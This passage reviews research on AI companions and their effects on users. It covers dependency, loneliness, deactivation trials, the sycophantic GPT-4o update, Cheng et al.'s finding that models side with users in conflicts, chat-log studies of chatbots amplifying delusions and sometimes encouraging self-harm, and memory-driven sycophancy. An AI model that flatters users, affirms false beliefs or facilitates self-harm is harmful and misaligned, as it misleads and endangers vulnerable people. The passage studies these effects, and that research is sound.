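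Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, since people can go on wanting things they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues interpret their results as an early sign of this split. A fall in excitement isn't worrying by itself, since it also happens in good marriages, but spouses in those marriages usually come to feel better understood. Participants in this trial felt less understood as the weeks passed. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite trend. The two studies used different models, topics and questions, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

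Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, a setting of about +0.5. At +1, people liked the agent less and were less attached to it, perhaps because they found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. A company that adjusted its agent purely for engagement would therefore have no reason to make it extremely clingy, and would probably settle near +0.5, where attachment is also highest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking over time. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of 0.28.

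### The dependency profile

The researchers worked out whether each person's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month, because averages can't show whether the same people liked the agent less and wanted it more. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the agent more but were less sad to stop. The remaining 23% liked it less but were sadder to stop, which Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile.

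There was one extra case of this profile for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking agent instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The effect was larger for people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking agent, the combination most like a companion app. There was one extra case for every 11 of them, compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding agent.

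The classification used only the direction of each change, so a person whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. It therefore doesn't show that 23% of participants became dependent. The trial also fixed how often people used the agent, so it couldn't show whether those with the profile would have used it more if they could choose how often. They may be at higher risk of dependence, but only a longer study could show that.

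After four weeks in the trial, people who used warm, relationship-seeking versions did not detectably differ on average from people who used cold versions in emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social ties). For emotional health, the estimate makes an average difference of more than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. Warm versions improved people's mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

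### Why the single-session comparison is not causal

Everyone in the main trial talked to some version of the agent for a month, so there was no group without AI conversation to compare them with. To get some idea of the difference, Kirk and colleagues ran a separate study in which 1,506 other people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

After the month-long trial, participants were more interested in AI companionship than people who had only one session. At the end of each study, the researchers offered participants a chance to spend a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the agent. After a month, 44% accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice as high as after a single session. People who had debated policy for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while those who had discussed emotions for a month had about the same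 emotional health as that group.

A month of use may not have caused these differences, because the researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the agent within each study, but not to one study or the other. People willing to commit to 21 sessions may have been lonelier, keener on AI or less busy than people willing to do one. Having a paid task every weekday could also affect someone's mood, whatever the task. Kirk and colleagues took account of participants' health at the start, but this can't remove differences they didn't measure. They suggest that emotional conversations may take the place of something more useful, which is plausible but still a guess.

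### Two trials with no overall effect

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these conditions significantly affected the outcomes. However, participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialized less with other people.

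The trial's second result, about heavy use, is a correlation, though headlines could easily present it as causal because it comes from a randomized experiment. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants decided for themselves how long to continue after the first five minutes. The associations were also small, and the trial had no group that didn't use the chatbot.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group expressed a greater wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but this difference had disappeared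 by day 21.

Participants who most wanted company at the start tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive ones. But their scores on a standard social health questionnaire did not support these reports. Participants with poor mental health, low self-esteem or high loneliness did not report larger effects than the rest.

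Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group who had kept playing. De Freitas's *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this as complicating the view that AI companions are inherently addictive. The result is evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion will be hooked, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because these participants were assigned to use Replika. They were also asked not to tell it anything sensitive, for their own security, which may have weakened the chain at its first step. And with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect on loneliness smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations, which is several times the size of most effects in this field.

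Attachment and dependence may also develop separately. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people were encouraged to have daily social and emotional conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. Their attachment to it increased, but their dependence did not. In an older three-week study by Croes and Antheunis, people who talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku came to like it less and tell it less about themselves. Mitsuku predates today's language models, so its weaker replies may explain why no bond formed.

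### Loneliness and heavy use

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) reports experiments in which talking to one worked about as well as talking to another person. Other research finds that the heaviest users are often the loneliest. Both findings can be true, because the loneliest people may seek that relief most often.

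If lonely people turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness or reduce it slightly. This is called reverse causation. Something else could also cause both loneliness and heavy use. For example, a person who moves to a new city may lose touch with friends and start talking to an AI in the same month.

Surveying the same people over time gives some evidence of whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse, since a cause should come before its effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more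 stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

Elizabeth Dunn believes that loneliness leads people to seek out AI companionship, and that this may in turn make them lonelier. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, which calls the study exploratory, she said that the first effect is intuitive and the second more surprising. She could well be right, but even if chatbot use comes before loneliness, that alone doesn't show that it caused the loneliness. For example, someone whose marriage is failing may begin to confide in a chatbot months before the separation that leaves them isolated.

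Users of dedicated companions show a similar pattern, which closely fits the proposed chain. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later and to tell it more about themselves. People with higher engagement at follow-up spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

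The evidence for each step is weaker than the fit suggests. Early engagement predicted later well-being only indirectly, through engagement at follow-up, which the researchers measured in the same survey as well-being and time with other people. A person who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and turned to Character.AI as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample didn't return for the follow-up, and the indirect associations were only about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations.

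Harm may be concentrated in certain users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research from the same group in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. These people would have the most to lose if the companions did lower well-being, but reverse causation is also hardest to rule out for them, since a small network and a need for support are both reasons to be unhappy.

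### Displacement without attachment

The best evidence that AI use reduces contact with people comes from users who mostly weren't looking for a relationship. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, adapted the deactivation method from research on Facebook. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services.

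Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and had more in-person contact. They spent about as much time working as before. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and broader well-being did not detectably change.

Productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only about 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some people who gave it up said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead. Giving up ChatGPT seems to have led them to have small conversations they would otherwise have skipped. If so, an agent can displace human contact even when nobody feels attached to it, and making the agent less warm would not necessarily help.

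The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and may have expected to benefit from a break. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. About a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but a loneliness effect this small could still depend on who stayed in the trial.

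This result doesn't contradict the null finding by Kirk and colleagues, because their trial compared warm agents with cold ones, while this one compared having an AI assistant with not having one. Nobody has run a comparable deactivation trial with a large group of people who use AI mainly for companionship. Such a trial would be the most direct test of the later part of the chain, though people who are strongly attached might refuse to take part, or suffer if they did.

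### Leaving or losing an agent

Some attached users have trouble ending the relationship even when they want to. Knox and colleagues point out that relationships with AI have no natural endpoint. People drift apart from friends when they change schools or jobs, while an agent stays available as long as the company keeps it running. Replika users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. In a post from around 2022, one user worried about what would happen to his Replika if he could no longer talk to it. He knew it was a program but said this did not stop him caring.

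The company can also end the relationship. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites earlier research in which disruptions to an established companion left users feeling distressed, rejected or bereaved. These reports are good evidence that the distress exists, since people are describing their own feelings. They don't show how common it is or how long it lasts, and no experiment has taken a long-standing companion away from its users to find out.

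### What severe cases can and cannot show

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases, including the deaths of young users that led to the Setzer and Raine lawsuits. Knox and colleagues describe suicides as "allegedly caused in part" by intense relationships with AI companions and regard extreme cases as the most visible of a wider range of harms.

In a well-documented case, chat logs may show exactly what an agent wrote to someone in crisis, whether it offered help, and whether it encouraged the person to hide their feelings from their family. If the agent failed in either respect, one log is enough to prove that the product can fail that way, and the company doesn't need a randomized trial before fixing it.

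A single suicide seldom shows whether the person would have lived if the agent had behaved differently or had not existed. Despair may itself lead someone to use a chatbot heavily. Counting cases doesn't solve this problem. About 14 in 100,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 1,400 of a product's 10 million users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone. To show that the product raised the risk, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

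Trials can't rule out rare but serious harm either. If none of a trial's 2,000 participants is seriously harmed, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 670, which would be about 15,000 people among 10 million users. Trials also tend to exclude or protect the people at greatest risk. Kirk and colleagues, for example, monitored their participants' welfare throughout and gave them a button for reporting harm. So a month-long trial that finds no average effect is consistent with a death linked to a chatbot.

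Online posts offer many more cases but raise similar problems. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities for signs of behavioural addiction in users' accounts of their AI companions. It found signs of disruption to daily life or offline relationships in 25% of the interactions with agents that acted as coaches. Users whose agents had romantic roles more often showed a different sign, using the agent to manage their mood. These findings suggest that looking only at AI romances would miss some of the harm.

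The 25% is a share of the interactions people chose to post about, though, and people whose use causes no trouble have less reason to post. For the largest community, the researchers kept only posts above a popularity threshold, which probably favoured dramatic stories. They also inferred the signs of addiction from the text, without any diagnosis. Researchers can use posts like these to decide which problems to ask about in a survey or a trial, but not to estimate how many users have them.

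## What changes when the system answers back?

When a man tells a companion app about a quarrel with his sister, its reply is about that quarrel. If he adds that she called him selfish, the app can ask whether that word hurt. This is simulated reciprocity, in which the agent responds to what the user discloses as a caring partner would but has no stake of its own in the relationship.

Such an agent is like a good confidant in some ways. It responds to what he has just written, and it is available at three in the morning. But it has no needs, so it never tires of hearing about the sister or wants to talk about its own week, and he can't let it down. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, add that these conversations carry no risk of rejection, and that a user who dislikes the agent's manner can give it new instructions or start a fresh chat. They worry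 that socially anxious people may come to prefer such conversations and so get less of the human contact that would help them recover. A friend's limits can also be informative, because the man learns something about how he sounds if the friend sighs at the fifth retelling.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes limits on human flattery. A human flatterer usually wants something, such as a promotion, and colleagues may notice and roll their eyes. A language model has no such motive, affirms people on any topic, and does so where nobody else is watching. It may also drop an objection as soon as the user pushes back. Having no motive could make its praise more convincing, since people discount compliments from someone who wants a favour.

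A feed also reacts to its user. If the man watches a video about cutting off toxic relatives, he will probably get more of them. But the feed responds only to his behaviour, and he has to work out for himself whether any of it applies to his sister. Other people can also object, for example in the comments, though they often don't, especially in communities where everyone agrees. In a private chat, the agent has only his side of the story, and nobody else sees its answer. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin et al., 2026) calls the relationship between a user and a feed "largely unidirectional", which understates how much feeds adapt to clicks. But its main point still seems right: in a chat, the user's reasoning shapes each reply, and the reply can then shape the next step in that reasoning.

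### How ratings come to reward agreement

Sycophancy means affirming a user's views or actions when they don't warrant it. A company can produce it in post-training without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during this stage the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. As in a feed, the result depends on how much weight each signal gets.

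Suppose a user asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister. Reply A raises her side of the story. It scores 0.8 on the company's main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up ratings. Reply B tells him he did the right thing, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-up ratings make up 20% of the total score, A scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, B scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes replies like B more common. These numbers are invented, but people do tend to reward agreement. Au Yeung and colleagues cite research in which paid raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were accurate.

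Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. It also says that users' stored memories sometimes made the problem worse. Before the release, results from the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no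 release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is plausible because the man who hears that he was right about his sister may give a thumbs-up immediately and regret it only months later. Outsiders can't check how much the new signal contributed, and OpenAI calls its own assessment early. Still, companies seldom explain their own mistakes in such detail, and this account shows that the usual product tests can favour a worse agent.

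### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common tendency. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writers of all these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

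They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI agent that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight turns, people with the endorsing agent rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

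In the imagined conflicts, these judgements depended on whether the reply took the person's side. A warm, human-like style made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that the advice came from a human, although they trusted advice labelled as AI less. People also rated the endorsing replies as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back, so a company that relied on such ratings would have little reason to fix the problem.

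It is less clear that endorsement did the damage, because the experiments had no neutral agent. The endorsing agent may have made people less willing to apologize, or the disapproving one may have made them more willing. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people that did include a neutral agent. After one conversation about a conflict, people who talked to a sycophantic agent did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Blame and willingness to apologize are different outcomes, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that some of the gap between 50% and 75% is a benefit of disagreement.

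### How friends start to compare badly

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people to test how affirmation from AI affects users' other relationships. At the outset, participants said they wanted emotional support much more from friends and family than from AI. But those who discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic agent rated its emotional support higher than others rated a neutral agent's. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend or relative understand the problem, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. These effects were small, but they suggest how calling a friend might come to seem unnecessary.

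The three-week trial, one of the five studies, tested whether such effects last. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their agent and from people close to them. They still preferred to ask people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic agent than with the neutral one.

The trial's small drop in satisfaction with real social contact, which came without any drop in time spent with others, was *d* = 0.20. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations:

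*d* = (5.70 − 5.51) / 0.95 = 0.20

In a random pair with one person from each group, the person with the neutral agent would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the agents had no effect. That difference is too small to notice in a single friend, but it could matter a good deal across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts.

The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the drop in satisfaction could be explained by an intermediate factor, the gap between how well people felt understood by other humans and by the agent. This gap was 0.56 points with the neutral agent and 0.13 with the sycophantic one, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. Multiplying the change in the gap by the strength of that tendency gives a drop in satisfaction of 0.079 points, or 41% of the total drop of 0.19. Feeling understood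 by the agent did not explain the drop on its own.

The 41% figure is less certain than the drop itself. The researchers assigned the agents at random, but they couldn't assign the gap. Someone who has had a bad month with friends might report both a smaller gap and less satisfaction. The satisfaction measure was also exploratory, meaning the trial was not mainly designed to test it. The conditions favoured a difference between the agents, because the suggested topics involved questionable actions, such as refusing to help someone, and software removed any remaining validation from the neutral agent's replies. Ordinary chatbots discussing ordinary problems may well differ less.

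Offering users a choice of agents probably wouldn't solve the problem. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging agent without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### When user and agent strengthen the same false belief

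Agreement becomes more dangerous when the belief is a delusion, a false belief that evidence doesn't shift. Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop. A user suggests that his coworkers are plotting against him, and the agent treats this as plausible. He becomes more certain and says so, and that message becomes part of the input for the agent's next reply. They call this a technological *folie à deux*, after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. In their simulations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but a language model played the user, so the simulations mainly tested how the agent behaves.

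*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) later examined 391,562 messages from 19 people's real conversations with chatbots. These people, or their families, reported that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Software classified the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of theirs. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

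*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same logs to estimate who influences whom. In its model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. If such messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence accumulates, as attachment does in the toy model of repeated sessions. The table shows how many turns each kind of influence takes to halve, and how much the accumulated influence typically multiplied the odds that a message would be delusional.

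| Influence | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User's own earlier messages on later ones | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's own earlier messages on later ones | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message affected the chatbot very strongly at first, but the effect vanished quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was initially weaker but lasted longer. Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made it fit the logs significantly worse.

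The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect. This makes sense, since the model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far. Once a chatbot has told a user that they have discovered faster-than-light travel, a consistent next reply will build on that claim. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem. A test of whether a chatbot resists a delusional user would not show whether it can recover after it has agreed.

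"Influence" is a stronger word than the data can support. The model shows that one side's messages help predict the other's, but a long conversation about a secret mission would contain many delusional messages from both sides simply because the topic hadn't changed. The labels are also rough. For about a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional, most human raters would have disagreed. Mehta and colleagues could not test for influence with an experiment, because that would mean trying to make people delusional.

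### Whether the illness comes first

Delusions have long featured technology. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that a machine controlled them through invisible wires, and later patients believed they were receiving messages from radios and televisions. Someone who becomes psychotic today may well have delusions about ChatGPT, as they might once have had about the radio. On this view, the chatbot supplies the content of an illness that would have developed anyway.

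In some cases the illness clearly came first. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot could have slowed his recovery, but it can't have caused the original illness.

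Larger collections of cases are harder to interpret. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, about half of them by relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found delusions in 102 reports, and the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Only 32.4% of all reports mentioned an earlier mental illness and 5.9% an earlier psychotic disorder, while 44.9% suggested that a new illness had begun.

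These figures probably understate earlier illness, so they are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that the illness comes first. Among people who reported their own case, 54.7% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. The figure was 8.9% for cases reported by others, but the form for those reports did not ask about earlier diagnoses. The clinicians also often disagreed about whether an illness was new. Many of the harms began between April and September 2025, which roughly fits the timing of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI withdrew that update within days, and chatbot use was also growing quickly.

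OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Au Yeung and colleagues convert to roughly 560,000 people. As with suicides, this count doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the harm, since many of these people might have been ill anyway. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) notes that the diagnosis is unknown in most published cases, and considers the comparison with *folie à deux* more figurative than accurate. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse.

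That conclusion seems right about what has been proven. But the objection is stronger against the claim that chatbots make otherwise healthy people psychotic than against the claim that they can make a developing delusion worse, because someone who was already vulnerable can still be harmed by months of confirmation. Many people have odd ideas that never take over their lives. Mehta and colleagues suggest that whether such ideas become an illness depends partly on how firmly someone holds them and how much they think about them, and a chatbot that keeps returning to an idea could plausibly increase both.

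### The case for a system that answers

A system that can respond to someone's reasoning can also help them. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model instructed to argue against it. The model answered each person's own evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. A feed could have shown these people a general debunking video, but it couldn't have responded to the particular detail that convinced each of them. The result may not extend to clinical delusions, because contradicting a delusion directly often doesn't work.

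There is also some evidence that chatbots can provide comfort and treatment. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, since almost any attention may help, but many people seeking therapy do end up on one. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users credit chatbots with reducing their suicidal thoughts.

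This help can be unreliable. In the 19 chat logs, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4%, so it sometimes acknowledged someone's pain without referring them to a person who could help. In 9.9% of cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. These rates may not hold for newer models, because most of the conversations whose model the researchers could identify were with GPT-4o. The people in the logs were also unusually severe cases.

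## What changes when the system remembers the user and keeps a character?

When a man tells an app that his sister called him selfish, the app doesn't need memory to reply. If it asks a week later whether she has phoned, it is using something it stored about him. Feeds also store a lot about their users, but mostly as numbers.

A feed's models typically represent each user as a long list of numbers, which training adjusts to help predict what that user will do. Each post also has a list, and the better the two lists match, the more interest the model predicts. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one that tracked cooking and one that tracked football. For a user with the list (0.9, 0.1), a cooking video with (0.8, 0) would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72, and a football clip with (0, 0.9) would score 0.09. Real lists may have hundreds of numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone could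 name.

Users never see these numbers, though some notice the results and say that TikTok "knows" them. Unlike a feed, an agent can bring up last week's quarrel and ask how it ended, because its software stores sentences such as "his sister called him selfish". The experiments so far give little support to the idea that memory is what attaches users to agents, even though people usually take it as a sign of care when someone remembers such things.

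### How an agent gets its memory and character

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple design that AI assistants increasingly use. Software writes notes about the user after each message or conversation, and adds all of the notes to the model's instructions when the user starts a new conversation.

When a product has too many notes to give the model at once, it can retrieve only some of them. Software converts each note and the user's new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, compares them, and gives the model the notes that match the message most closely. A feed matches users with posts in a similar way, but here the model receives the notes as text and can quote them to the user.

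Other systems store summaries. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a second language model summarized each day's conversation and then combined the daily summaries into weekly ones. The summaries covered facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the agent's advice, and anything the agent had said about its own identity. Including the agent's statements about itself helps keep its character consistent. Without a summary or the earlier conversation in its input, an agent that says it loves rain on Monday may say it hates rain on Thursday.

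Two models following the same persona instructions and notes can still write very differently. A familiar character therefore depends on the model, the instructions and the notes, and a company can replace any of them.

### Does memory make people more attached?

In the Kirk trial, 999 people talked to an agent that had summaries of their earlier conversations, and 997 talked to one that started fresh each day. When asked whether the agent seemed to remember previous conversations, people gave average ratings of 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without it. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the agent, or on their emotional or social health.

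Memory did move people's ratings of the agent about 3 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and it made AI seem about 4.5 points more conscious. A relationship-seeking manner had much larger effects, of about 14 and 11 points. Among people whose agent had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions also rated it 13 points more personalized. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalization may explain why real memory added so little.

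In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested memory more directly in a trial at Google DeepMind. Participants talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days, with a different topic each day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the model. The first received a growing summary of the person's earlier sessions. The second received a description based on a long questionnaire about the person's life, hobbies and personality, which all participants had filled in beforehand. The third received no personal information. The analysis covered 992 people who completed all five sessions.

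Closeness to the AI rose by about 0.15 points per session in all three groups. Averaged over the sessions, it was 4.18 with memory, 4.22 with the questionnaire and 4.16 with neither. People also found the AI more competent and useful over the days, and described their conversations as deeper and more intimate, again with no detectable difference between groups. Repeated use was associated with larger changes than personalization was.

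Everyone had all five sessions, though, so the trial can't show that the sessions caused these changes. People may have become used to the questions, or found the later topics more personal. The trial also can't rule out that memory modestly raised average closeness, by up to about 0.3 points, or roughly half the rise between the first session and the last.

In an exploratory analysis, software counted the personal details in people's messages. The count rose faster with memory than without it, although the difference in the average count narrowly missed statistical significance. People did not describe the conversations with memory as more intimate, so if this result holds up, memory may lead people to reveal more without realizing it.

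People also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice after five days with the memory version or the unpersonalized one, but not with the questionnaire version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that drawing on many survey answers makes an AI seem more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, while recalling yesterday's conversation makes it seem more human. This is a guess made after seeing the results, and another finding counts against it. After using the memory version, people were less likely than the unpersonalized group to think it acceptable to seek advice or care from chatbots.

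### Why a few weeks may be too short

The agent in the five-day DeepMind trial had little to remember, since even by the last session the summary covered at most about 80 minutes of conversation. A companion that someone has used for three years could bring up a dead parent's birthday or a job they once dreaded, and no trial has tested memories like these.

A short trial could miss a large effect of memory on attachment. In the toy model of attachment, 90% of attachment survives from one day to the next and each session adds 1. If memory raised the surviving share to 95%, attachment after five daily sessions would be 4.5 instead of 4.1. After twenty it would be 12.8 instead of 8.8, and in the long run it would approach 20 instead of 10. A gap as large as the one at twenty sessions would probably have shown up in the Kirk trial, which lasted about that long, so if memory does work this way,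 its effect is likely to be smaller or slower than in this example.

Both trials also gave people new topics to discuss, which made memory less useful than it would be to someone discussing their divorce from week to week. Without memory, that person would have to explain the divorce again every evening. They would also have to explain it again if they switched to a rival app, so memory could keep people with an agent by making it harder to leave, even if it doesn't make them fonder of it. Neither trial could test this, since participants had no rival agent to switch to.

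### What memory does to the replies

The evidence that memory changes what agents write is stronger. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 US students and summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by forum members. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

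| Model | Sycophantic replies without stored context | Estimated change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 percentage points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 percentage points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 percentage points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | No significant change |

The information in the profiles may not be the main cause of the rise in agreement. Full transcripts of the same conversations raised agreement by only 2 to 12 points in the first three models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. Instructions may also have mattered in the DeepMind trial. After the first session, people with the memory version were less inclined to take its advice than people with the unpersonalized version.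 The memory version had nothing to remember yet, and the two versions differed only in their instructions.

Memory can also change how a model explains a subject. When Jain and colleagues asked two of the models about US policy, the explanations moved closer to a student's political views only if the model could infer those views from earlier conversations. This is a little like a feed selecting posts a user will agree with, but the slant is inside a single answer, where it may be harder to notice.

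Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models by giving them notes about invented users. In 200 tests, the notes contained a belief or a claim about the user, and the question called for an objective answer. The median model deferred to the notes in 97% of them. In another 200, the notes included facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the median model used those facts inappropriately in 53%.

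These rates are poor estimates of how often models fail in ordinary conversations. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and counted a test as failed if any of three replies was bad. A model that gave bad replies 60% of the time would fail about 94% of such tests. But failures became much less common when the researchers turned memory off, so memory contributed to them. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of the sycophancy tests and 4% of the others.

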